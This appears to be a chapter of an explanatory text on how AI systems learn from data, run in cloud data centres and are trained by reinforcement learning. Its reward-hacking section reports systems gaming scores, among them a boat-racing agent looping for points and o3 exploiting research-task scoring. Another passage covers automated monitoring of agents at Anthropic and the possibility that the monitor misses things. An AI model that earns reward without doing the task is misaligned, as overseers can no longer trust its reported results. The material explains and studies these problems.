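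Performance on particular tasks is also harder to forecast than loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing results and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. On some tasks, performance gets worse as models grow, or gets worse before it improves, as *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes.

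Loss may still be a good way to compare models trained on the same data. *Small-Scale Experiments* relies on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that such models have the same abilities if they have the same loss, even when those abilities are hard to predict. But a bank can't tell from the loss whether either model can handle a disputed payment, so it would have to test that directly. To do the job, a model would also need tools, permission to use them and some way to recover from mistakes.

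### Data from use

A system can also collect training data while people use it. Someone who searches for "morgage", sees poor results and types "mortgage" has shown the search engine a misspelling and its correction. A translator who edits a machine-translated sentence provides a better version of it. Engineers can use such clicks, corrections and logs in the next round of training without paying anyone to label them. They still have to decide what each action means, which is often unclear. For example, a user who leaves a translation unchanged may have approved it or may not have read it.

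Systems also influence the behaviour they record. Imagine a music service with two equally good songs. Listeners click the song in the top position on 30% of visits and the song in second position on 10%, regardless of which song is where. After 1,000 visits, the top song has about 300 clicks and the other about 100. A model trained on these clicks will treat the top song as three times as popular and keep it there, where it will collect more clicks. Engineers can break this loop by sometimes swapping the songs at random, or by correcting for position.

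The bank faces a feedback loop that is harder to correct, because data from use tends to reveal which loans it wrongly granted but not which it wrongly refused. Suppose its model estimates that 20% of applicants from one district would default, although the true figure is 8%, and the bank refuses anyone whose risk is above 10%. It lends to nobody there, so it never sees the repayments that would correct the estimate, and even millions of loans in other districts may not help. If the model had instead rated a risky district as safe, the bank would have made the loans, recorded the defaults and learned from them.

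The bank could lend to a small random sample of the applicants that the model rejects. It would lose money when any of them defaulted, and someone at the bank has to decide whether what it learns from these loans is worth the loss, because the model can't.

### How much text is left

In an estimate published by the research institute Epoch AI, Villalobos and colleagues put the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens (90% confidence interval 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion), roughly 200 times Chinchilla's training set. They excluded low-quality text and allowed for training on the same text several times. They expected language models to use up this stock between 2026 and 2032 (80% interval), or earlier if companies trained small models on very large amounts of text.

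In 2022, an earlier version of this forecast wrongly predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It assumed that good training text consisted partly of books, papers and other edited sources. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages could work better, and that models could learn from several passes over the same text. These findings raised the estimate of the stock of usable text and moved the projected date to about 2028.

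It is too early to say whether the 2024 forecast is right, and outsiders can't easily check because leading companies rarely publish the size of their training sets. But computing power is outgrowing the supply of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates that the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold each year, while web text grows by 3%.

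#### Reading the same text again

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured how much models learn from repeated text by comparing them with models trained on fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five passes for models trained at up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. This broadly agrees with a 2023 result that up to about four passes are nearly as good as fresh text.

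*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) showed that extra passes over the same text can do harm, because a model eventually overfits and its loss on new text rises. The formula from the 2023 work had implied that extra passes could become useless but never harmful. Larger models overfit sooner. In one comparison with 500 million tokens of text, the Chinchilla formula recommended a model with 700 million parameters and ten passes, while the 2026 formula recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The team trained both with the same amount of computing, and the larger model predicted new text clearly better.

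Better training methods can also reduce the amount of text a model needs. Kim and colleagues pulled the parameters towards zero much more strongly than usual, which reduces overfitting, and averaged the predictions of several models. They estimate that these methods reach the same loss as standard training with about a fifth as much text. They worked mainly with 200 million tokens, a tiny amount by current standards, and extrapolated from those results to claim that the saving persists with more text.

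#### Text written by models

Developers can also train on synthetic data, meaning text that a model has generated. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues thought it had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow areas such as mathematics and coding. More recent experiments suggest that it can help more widely. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that models trained on a mixture of real and synthetic text performed best. The best share of synthetic text was about 12.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 25% for one with 6 billion.

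The main worry is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose the rarer parts of human language. Suppose a word makes up one in 1,000 words of real text, and a model that matches this frequency writes 1,000 words to train the next model. There is a 37% chance that the word never appears. If it doesn't, a next model that learns only by counting words will never use it, and neither will any model trained only on its output. The word can come back if developers keep real text in the training data.

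Theory and simulations support this worry, but *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) notes that large-scale evidence is limited, especially where developers keep a substantial share of natural text. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) tested models with up to 12 billion parameters on training data that was up to 50% synthetic, and found that modest synthetic shares worked. Collapse therefore looks like a real danger for models trained only on each other's output. It is much less well established for the mixtures that developers use, although the largest models may behave differently. Developers who collect web pages also may not know how much of their mixture is synthetic, because people post generated text online.

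### Biased and missing data

Collecting more data reduces chance errors but not systematic ones. Suppose 1% of a bank's payments are fraudulent, but customers report only seven frauds in ten, and the bank labels the rest as genuine. With 10,000 payments, the bank will estimate a fraud rate of about 0.7%, typically give or take 0.08 percentage points. With 10 million payments, the margin shrinks to about 0.003 points, but the estimate is still about 0.7% instead of the true 1%.

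The hospital program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had the same kind of problem. Records from more hospitals would have helped it predict treatment costs, but those costs would still have understated how ill Black patients were.

A very large dataset can also contain almost nothing about some of the system's users. Hanada recalls that automatic subtitles used to fail on his Japanese accent but worked for a colleague with an Indian accent. He jokes that either his accent was too bad or the data were biased. More recordings of accents the system already handled would probably not have helped him much.

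Some written languages have the same problem because they have far less text than others. According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), earlier work on bilingual models found that good text in another language can partly make up for the shortage. People still have to find or write text in the language itself to cover the rest.

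## What cloud computing adds

Companies use cloud data centres to store and process data, train models, run a trained model for many users at once, and update or switch off every copy of it from one place. Running and updating a model happen during use, so they have more effect on how often a person intervenes than storage and training, which happen while people are still teaching the system.

### Processing data on many machines

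Suppose a bank wants its fraud model to compare each payment with the customer's average. Computing those averages takes only simple arithmetic, but it requires reading years of records. In the early 2000s, a disk read about 30 megabytes a second, so a single disk needed nearly eight days to read 20 terabytes. Two thousand disks working in parallel could read the same data in under six minutes.

*MapReduce* (Dean and Ghemawat, 2004) described how Google spread such jobs over thousands of ordinary PCs. The programmer writes two short functions, "map" and "reduce". For the bank, the map function would read a payment and output the card number with the amount. The system then sends all amounts for the same card to the same machine, where the reduce function averages them. If one machine finds payments of 20 and 40 euros for a card and another finds a payment of 90, a third machine receives all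 three and computes an average of 50.

Before MapReduce, Google's programmers had to write a lot of extra code to divide the data, move it between machines and handle breakdowns. MapReduce does this for them. A coordinating program regularly contacts every machine and reassigns the work of any that don't respond. During one job, network maintenance cut off groups of 80 machines at a time for several minutes, and the coordinator reran their work on other machines. It also deals with slow machines by starting second copies of the last unfinished tasks and using whichever copy finishes first. Without these backups, a test job that sorted data took 44% longer.

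The storage system worked in a similar way, cutting files into 64-megabyte blocks and usually keeping three copies of each on different machines, so a broken disk rarely meant lost data. Engineers no longer had to step in for each failure, but if the coordinator failed, the job stopped and its owner had to restart it. None of this automation used machine learning.

### Training on many chips

Dean and Ghemawat estimated nothing about neural networks, but the amount of work in training one is easy to approximate:

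operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

To make a prediction, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. Backpropagation takes about twice as much work, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Training Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. A chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 47 years to do this, while a thousand such chips would need about 17 days if coordinating them took no extra time.

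A company can rent those chips for the 17 days without building a data centre. At an assumed price of two dollars per chip-hour, this would cost about 800,000 dollars.

Training is harder to divide than averaging payments, because each correction to the parameters starts from the result of the previous one. The chips therefore have to share their results after every batch. In the method called data parallelism, each chip has a full copy of the model. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, describes the steps:

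1. The program splits a batch of examples evenly among the chips.
2. Each chip computes the loss and the gradient for its own examples.
3. The system combines the chips' gradients into one gradient for the whole batch.
4. It sends this gradient back to every chip.
5. Every chip makes the same update, so the copies remain identical.

For example, two chips can each process one of the two borrowers from the loan example. Both copies of the model start with weights of zero. The first chip gets the borrower who defaulted and computes the same gradients as before, −0.5 and −0.3. The second gets the borrower who repaid and computes 0.5 and 0.05, because its copy hasn't yet learned from the first borrower. The averages are 0 and −0.125, so with a step size of 1, both chips change their weights to 0 and 0.125.

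A single computer that processed both borrowers in one batch would get the same weights. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) checks this for a small neural network by splitting a batch into four parts. The averaged gradients matched those from the undivided batch to within 0.000000015, a difference due to rounding. If the parts differ in size, the program has to count the larger ones more in the average.

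People still have to adjust the training to the number of chips. According to *Dive into Deep Learning*, when engineers add chips, they usually enlarge the batch to keep the workload per chip the same, and they may then have to increase the step size too.

### The largest clusters

The largest data centres have far more than a thousand chips. Epoch AI measures their computing power in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that can do roughly the 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second assumed above. The most powerful data centre had about 100,000 H100 equivalents in September 2024. By late May 2026, the most powerful was Meta's Prometheus site, with about 760,000. The record has doubled about every seven months.

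The largest site by electrical power in November 2026 was New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts its capacity at about 1,037 megawatts, compared with 946 for Colossus 2 and 824 for OpenAI's site in Abilene. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The site capacities are estimates from evidence such as satellite images and permits, and about one in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

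Training Chinchilla on 760,000 H100s would take much longer than the half hour or so that simple division gives, because the chips would spend nearly all their time exchanging gradients. *The Life of a Token* (2026) explains that in data parallelism, each chip has to exchange about as much data as the whole model contains. At two bytes per parameter, that is 140 gigabytes for Chinchilla. If each batch has 4 million tokens, the computing for one update takes about 4.2 seconds on 1,000 chips but only 5.5 milliseconds on 760,000, while the amount of data each chip has to exchange stays the same.

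A model of this size doesn't fit into the 80 gigabytes of memory on a standard H100. Engineers therefore also split the model, for example by putting different layers on different chips, which reduces the data that each chip has to exchange. Companies use the largest clusters to train larger models on more text. Epoch AI points out that one data centre may run many separate jobs at once. Its total capacity therefore doesn't indicate the size of any single training run.

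### One model for millions of cases

A clerk who spends a minute on each card payment can check 480 in an eight-hour day. A bank with a million payments a day would need to train about 2,100 clerks. With machine learning, the bank trains one model and copies its parameters to as many machines as it needs.

Running a language model also takes less computing per token than training it, about two operations per parameter instead of six, because it doesn't require backpropagation. In the 17 days after training, the same 1,000 chips could in theory process 4.2 trillion tokens, enough for 2.1 billion cases of 2,000 tokens each. The real number would be lower, because chips that generate text one token at a time spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

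People can't check cases nearly this fast. If clerks spent a minute approving each of the model's decisions, the bank would still need 2,100 of them. It would save almost nothing unless it let the model decide most payments alone. Cheap computing therefore gives the bank a strong reason to drop individual approval, even though it doesn't make the model's decisions more reliable.

Agents take this further because each one makes many decisions. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026 on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to figures the company published that September. The figure leaves out customers' agents and those on Anthropic's other platforms. Many of the agents counted may be copies of the same model, and the figure doesn't measure how much each one achieved.

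The agents made more than a billion decisions that month, or about 370 a second. If a person needed ten seconds to check each one, about 3,700 people would have to be working at all times. Anthropic instead used an automatic monitor to check every action before the agent carried it out. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or over 21,000 in the month. A second system looked for problems afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of these reached a person. The low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents rarely did anything wrong or that the monitor missed things, and the published numbers aren't enough to tell which.

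The number of agents is also a poor measure of how independently each one works. An engineer could run ten agents and approve every plan they make, while a colleague leaves a single agent alone for a week. By Anthropic's rating, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning it could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* quotes the company as saying that Claude was "not operating fully autonomously" in any part of the work it measured.

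### Correcting every copy at once

When a model runs on the operator's own servers, the operator can log every request, limit what the model may do, replace it or switch it off. Suppose thieves discover that the bank's model never blocks purchases under five euros. The bank can correct the model once, and within minutes the new version will check every shop's payments. Explaining the trick to 2,100 clerks would take much longer. The bank can also use its logs to help find the payments that the old version let through.

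An update can just as easily spread a new mistake. Careful operators first send a small share of cases to the new version and compare the results, so they can return to the old one if necessary. A bank that rents its model from another company may not control when the model is updated, and may have tested only the version that was just replaced.

Identical copies of a model also help thieves. If the same model judges every payment, a trick that works in one shop will probably work in all of them, whereas a trick that fools one human clerk may not fool the next.

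### When the centre fails

Shared computers can also fail for everyone at once. If 100 banks run separate systems that each break down one day in 1,000, and the failures are independent, the chance that five or more banks are down on a given day is less than one in ten million. If all the banks instead rent from one equally reliable provider, each still loses one day in 1,000, but all 100 lose the same day, so customers cannot get around the problem by using a card from another bank.

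Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had a failure of this kind on 19 and 20 October 2025. It began in the Northern Virginia region with DynamoDB, a database that many other services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's address book. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains that one program regularly wrote a new plan for which addresses to list, and three copies of another program applied the plans.

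That night, one of the three copies was running unusually late. A second copy applied a newer plan and started deleting old ones. The late copy then replaced the newer plan with its own outdated one, which the second copy deleted. This left DynamoDB with an empty entry in the address book. The automation couldn't repair the entry, so engineers restored it about two and a half hours after the failure began.

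By then the problem had spread to the system that manages AWS's servers. That system had lost its connections to the servers and became overloaded when it tried to restore them all. AWS had no established procedure for this, so its engineers tried several remedies before they limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines. Later that morning, automatic health checks were taking working equipment out of service, so engineers switched off the automation responsible.

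*AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), by the network monitoring company ThousandEyes, says the disruption lasted over 15 hours and affected services including Slack and Snapchat. The Pragmatic Engineer, a software newsletter, says the disruption affected thousands of sites and apps, and it criticises AWS's account for not explaining why the repair took so long. Customers couldn't open a support case for almost three hours because the outage also affected the support system.

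The fault had nothing to do with machine learning, but an AI service that depended on DynamoDB in that region would have failed too. Normally, the automation kept hundreds of thousands of DNS records up to date, far more than people could manage by hand. Engineers still had to handle the one sequence of events that the automation's designers hadn't foreseen. AWS then disabled the automation worldwide until it could fix the flaw. It could disable it everywhere only because it controlled every copy.

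### Models outside the operator's control

Some models run on a phone, a laptop or a factory machine. They keep working when the network fails, which is partly why self-driving cars carry their own computers. The user's data can also stay on the device. The manufacturer can usually send updates, but not to a device that is offline or whose owner refuses them.

Developers give up much more control when they publish a model as open weights, meaning anyone can download its parameters. A model of Chinchilla's size would fit on an ordinary disk. The developer can remove the file from its website and publish a better version, but can't delete the copies other people have made. Those people can also fine-tune their copies, for example to remove safeguards.

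| | Developer's own servers | User's device | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can log its use | The developer | The user, or the developer if the device reports back | Whoever runs the copy |
| Who can correct it | The developer, for everyone at once | The developer, if the device accepts updates | Whoever runs the copy |
| Who can switch it off | The developer | The user, and sometimes the developer | Whoever runs the copy |
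| What happens if the developer's servers fail | Every user loses access | The model keeps working | Existing copies keep working |

Many people run open-weight models on rented cloud servers. The cloud company can shut down those copies, and an outage of its servers will stop them, but neither affects a copy on someone's own computer.

Moving a model out of the data centre changes who can stop it, but not how much it does without human involvement. The bank's simple payment model could run on one old computer and block payments all day with nobody watching, while a language model spread over thousands of chips may only draft letters that a clerk has to read and send. The cloud lets the bank handle more payments and letters, but doesn't by itself make either system more autonomous.

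## How systems learn from trial and error instead of human teaching

The bank's payment model learned from answers people supplied, and a language model learns mostly by predicting text people wrote. In reinforcement learning, a system instead tries actions and receives a score for how well each attempt went. People still have to decide what earns a high score, but they don't have to show the system the right action.

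The state is the situation the system faces, an action is what it does next, and the reward is the number it receives for the result. The policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and training changes the policy to make actions that earned more reward more likely.

### A choice between two actions

Suppose the bank trains a system on simulated card payments. The state is an unusually large payment, and the system can either block it or send the customer a request to confirm it. In this simulation, the payment is genuine and the customer always confirms, so sending the request earns a reward of 1 and blocking earns 0. The system starts with none of this information.

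The policy has a single parameter, θ, and the probability of asking follows the same formula as the loan model:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

With θ at zero, the system asks half the time. It tries the same payment four times, and happens to ask twice and block twice. The program then compares each attempt with the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each attempt in which the system asks has an advantage of 1, and each in which it blocks has an advantage of −1. To find the change in θ, the program multiplies the advantage by 1 − p for asking and by −p for blocking. All four results are 0.5, so with a step size of 1, θ rises to 0.5 and the probability of asking rises to 62%. If the system then asks three times and blocks once, the same calculation raises the probability to 72%.

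If all four attempts earn the same reward, none is better than the others, so the policy doesn't change. A system that never succeeds at a task therefore can't learn it this way. A reward also carries less information than a label, because it shows only how well the chosen action turned out, not what the right answer was. The system therefore usually needs many attempts, which cost little to run in a simulation but are expensive with real customers.

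### From human games to self-play

In the board game Go, a player makes a long series of moves and learns only at the end whether they were good enough. The first published version of AlphaGo, a program by Google's AI company DeepMind, learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by reinforcement learning. It beat the European champion in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

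DeepMind's next program, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a neural network that takes in the board position and its recent history, then produces a probability for every possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, a search program uses the network to explore 1,600 possible continuations and usually finds a stronger move than the network alone would choose.

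The program plays both sides. When a game ends, it labels every position +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Gradient descent then brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search's choices, and its estimates of who will win closer to the actual results. The improved network makes the next search stronger, so the next games provide better training examples.

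AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and trained for about three days without human intervention, playing 4.9 million games against itself. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attributed this to the program being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

That match overstates the benefit of leaving out human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. In a separate test, two changes to the network's design each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison, since it used the same algorithm and network design but also learned from human games and used hand-designed features. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master by 89 games to 11.

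Silver and colleagues also trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to imitate human experts. It predicted the experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of starting to train, which suggests that predicting expert moves is a different skill from winning.

People still gave AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go, which determine exactly what each move does to the board and who won. These rules made it possible to simulate and score games perfectly, and very few jobs allow both.

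### Ratings instead of answers

No rule determines which of two replies to an angry customer is better, so OpenAI asked people to judge. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company hired 40 contractors, who first wrote sample answers for fine-tuning GPT-3, a pretrained language model. They then ranked different answers to each of about 33,000 requests.

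From these rankings, the team trained a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score. The scores are meant to predict the contractors' choices:

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. When a contractor chooses B instead, gradient descent moves the two scores closer together. The finished reward model can rate as many new answers as training requires, without a person reading each one.

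The contractors preferred answers from a fine-tuned version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The largest fine-tuned version beat the original in 85% of comparisons. On tasks where the answer should have used only information in the request, the fine-tuned models still made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues also note that they trained the models on the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not on human values in general.

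In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic reduced human involvement further by replacing people's ratings of harmful answers with about ten written principles. A model first answered harmful requests, such as how to break into a neighbour's wifi. It then criticised each answer using a principle and rewrote it, and the team fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle. The team trained a reward model on these choices in the same way as on human rankings.

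People rated the resulting assistant as less harmful than one trained on human ratings of harm. One reason for trying the method was that crowd workers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests in the earlier ratings, and the earlier assistant could get stuck being evasive for the rest of a conversation.

People still did some of the teaching by rating helpfulness, and crowd workers had written many of the harmful requests. Bai and colleagues admit that they chose the principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way. In a follow-up paper, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) found that a single general principle could partly replace a long list, although specific principles remained useful. Writing ten sentences takes much less work than ranking thousands of answers, but each sentence affects the model's behaviour far more than any single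 ranking did. Bai and colleagues also warn that handing more of the supervision to AI may make it harder to see how decisions are made.

### Answers that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, answers can often be checked much more simply. A program can compare a final number with the known solution or run code on test cases. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used such checks to train a model called R1-Zero.

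Training started from a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters and skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked solutions. For each question, the model wrote 16 responses, each with reasoning followed by a final answer. It earned a reward for a correct final answer and another for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required places. The program then computed each response's advantage with the formula from the payment example. The full method also limits how far the probabilities can move in one step.

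Training took 10,400 steps of 32 questions each and produced about 5.3 million answers. The model's average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the team took the most common of several answers to each question. The 77.9% figure was 71.0% in the January 2025 preprint, and some summaries, such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), still have the older number.

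Nobody had shown R1-Zero how to reason through these questions, yet it began to write much longer solutions, check its steps and try other approaches. Guo and colleagues conclude that the pretrained model already had considerable potential to reason this way. They also note that its training text included a lot of mathematics and code, and web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. So reinforcement learning built partly on examples of reasoning the model had already seen. The starting score of 15.6% also mattered, because a model that got every answer wrong would have had no successes to reinforce.

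R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To turn the model into a usable assistant, called R1, the team brought back much of the teaching it had skipped, including thousands of sample conversations and 106,000 answers labelled safe or unsafe. It also added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance. The extra teaching did little for mathematics, as R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, hardly more than R1-Zero. It did much more for ordinary use, raising the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models answer general requests, from 24.7% to 87.6%.

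R1-Zero still needed a large collection of questions with known answers. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a model write its own exercises. Each exercise consists of a short program, an input and the resulting output, and the model has to work out whichever part is missing. For a program that doubles a number and adds one, the exercises look like this:

| What the model sees | What it has to find | How Python checks the answer |
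|---|---|---|
| The program and the input 3 | The output, 7 | Compares it with the real output |
| The program and the output 7 | An input that produces 7 | Runs the program on the proposed input |
| Pairs such as 3 and 7, or 5 and 11 | The program | Runs the proposed program on the inputs |

The same model earns rewards for solving exercises and for proposing useful ones. A proposed exercise earns nothing if the model always or never solves it. Otherwise, the reward is 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed, so an exercise solved in two of eight attempts earns 0.75. This formula gives the highest rewards to exercises that the model rarely solves, although Zhao and colleagues say that it favours moderate difficulty.

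After this training, the average mathematics score of a 7-billion-parameter model rose by 10.9 percentage points, although it had practised only on code. A version already specialised in programming gained 15.2 points. The method's average score across mathematics and code was 1.8 points higher than that of earlier methods that used human-made exercises.

The title refers to the exercises and their answers, for which the team used no outside data. People still wrote the pretraining text and the software that runs Python, and the researchers chose the three kinds of exercise and the reward formulas. With another base model, Llama 3.1, the training occasionally produced worrying chains of thought, which checking whether the code is right does nothing to discourage. The team calls for more work on safety.

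### Simulated workplaces

Developers have since extended the method from exercises to jobs by building environments, which are simulated settings with tasks, tools for an agent and a grader that scores the result. *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, which Barber and Denain published with Epoch AI, draws on interviews with 18 people at AI companies and at start-ups that build environments. It reports that mathematics and coding came first, and that office tasks such as filing reports and editing spreadsheets are now growing quickly.

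*EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) describes a simulated customer support company with 23 tools and over 2,500 records and other items. Experts wrote the rubrics, lists of what a good result must contain. After one pass through the training tasks, the language model GLM 4.6 completed 36.8% of tasks it had not practised, up from 25.4%. It also gained 7.4 points on a separate retail customer service test. This second gain is encouraging because a model that had learned only the quirks of one simulation would probably not have improved elsewhere. But the model still failed more than six in ten of the new tasks, and the results come from Surge AI, which built the environment.

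Other projects automate more of the grading. In *Agent-R²* (2026), a small 4-billion-parameter model learned from examples, then practised on 1,000 artificial office tasks. A larger model graded the resulting files against a rubric and reference files. The team rejected a judge that could use tools to examine the work because it would have been too slow for training. *ThinkingBox* (Jaloza, 2026) describes Microsoft's approach, which bases the reward on the state in which a task ends. For a refund, the check might be whether the right amount reached the right account, regardless of what the agent wrote.

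Building these workplaces has become a business. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one start-up received 16 million dollars for simulated jobs in October 2026. WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces*, which summarises a report in *The Atlantic*, describes an invented pillow manufacturer with salaries, e-mails and office gossip. Companies hire former lawyers, bankers and consultants to create the cases, such as a lawsuit over a death in a care home with more than 100 fictional documents.

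These specialists teach differently from the people who labelled photographs for ImageNet. After a lawyer builds one case and its rubric, a system may practise on that case thousands of times without the lawyer reading any of its attempts. However, any mistake in the rubric affects all of those attempts.

### Will experience replace human data?

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, predict that agents will soon learn mainly from their own experience. They expect the amount of this experience to eventually far exceed the human data used today. Their two main reasons are that the supply of human text that can still improve a strong model is running out, and that imitation can't produce discoveries nobody has made yet.

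Silver and Sutton make a similar objection to human ratings. An expert who rates a plan before anyone tries it will reject good ideas that look wrong to her, so the agent can't learn to do better than she expects. They want "grounded" rewards instead, which come from the consequences of an action. For example, the reward for a cake recipe would come from someone who had eaten the cake.

Results in mathematics support the case for learning by trial and error. DeepMind's AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated another hundred million by working with a program that checks proofs. It was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Companies also seem to be investing heavily in this approach. Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, argue that major gains in AI ability now come from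 using more computing power for reinforcement learning.

Trial and error is less able to replace human teaching when results are slow, expensive or hard to measure. AlphaGo Zero could lose millions of games at no cost beyond electricity and computer time. A bank that used trial and error to decide who gets a loan would have to wait years to see whether each borrower repaid, and it would lose money on those who didn't. It could simulate borrowers, but then its system would learn from the bank's assumptions about them.

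Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning never moved from simulations with exact rewards to open-ended problems. They think agents can now do so because the world offers many measurable signals, such as profits, exam results and heart rates. A user who wants to get fitter could have an agent whose reward combines heart rate, sleep and steps, with the mix adjusted over time according to how satisfied she is. They write that "a small amount of human data" could then support a great deal of autonomous learning.

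But each of these signals is a proxy, as treatment costs were for illness in the hospital program. A Spanish student can improve her exam results by practising the exam format without becoming much better at conversation. If she notices, her feedback may correct this, but then a person is still teaching the system what she wants. The proposal reduces the amount of human feedback and probably makes each piece more important.

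Simulations can also leave out what makes a job difficult. Understanding AI's *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* describes a robot from the company Figure that learned to walk in simulation and then walked in reality without further changes. Learning to hammer a nail this way works much less well, because the forces between a hand and a hammer are harder to simulate than a floor that stays still. The article argues that simulations of office work have the same problem, even though most of that work happens on computers.

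A test of agents that schedule meetings gives some support to this view. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026), agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the task gave the calendar's exact identifier, but only about 40% when it described the calendar in ordinary language. An environment that supplied the identifiers would have made the agents look much more useful than they were.

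The data that systems generate through trial and error will therefore probably outgrow human data first in fields like mathematics, where a computer can check millions of attempts easily and correctly. In most office work, people still have to invent the cases, decide what counts as success and find out whether the simulation resembles the job.

### Earning the reward without doing the task

Suppose the bank rewards an agent for each customer complaint it closes. Trying to solve the customer's problem leads to a closed complaint in eight of ten cases, while closing the complaint without solving anything always works. Closing it without solving anything therefore earns more reward on average, so training makes that action more likely, just as it made asking the customer more likely in the payment example. This is called reward hacking, in which a system earns reward without doing the intended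 task.

In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described training a system to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, using the game's points as the reward. Players are supposed to finish the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The system found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and never finished the race, yet it scored about 20% more on average than human players.

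Language models show the same problem on tasks closer to real work. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that OpenAI's o3 model tried to get a high score by exploiting the task or its scoring in 39 of 128 runs (about 30%) on a set of AI research tasks. On a broader set of mostly software tasks, it did so in only 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%). One likely reason is that the model could see how the research tasks calculated its score. These rates cover one model from 2025 and only the hacks METR detected, so they don't give a general rate for AI systems.

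The risk that a model will exploit its grader depends on the type of grader. Guo and colleagues avoided using a neural network to grade R1-Zero's reasoning tasks because they had seen models exploit such graders during long training. They needed one for R1's general answers, since no simple rule identifies a good reply. To limit the risk, they used preference-based rewards for only the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of training. They regard tasks that lack a reliable reward, such as writing, as an open problem for the method.

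Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently said that a good environment resists reward hacking. Models find ways to score well with the graders without doing the task as intended, and developers have to revise environments and tasks repeatedly to prevent this. Developers can't detect the problem from the reward alone, because it rises whether the agent is solving complaints or merely closing them. Someone at the bank would have to read a sample of the closed complaints or ask the customers.

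## When a system decides by itself and when it refers to a person

A fraud model may give a card payment a 5% chance of being fraudulent, but the bank still needs a rule that turns this probability into an action. A sensible rule depends on what each mistake costs. The system can approve the payment, block it, or refer it to an employee.

### The cheapest of three actions

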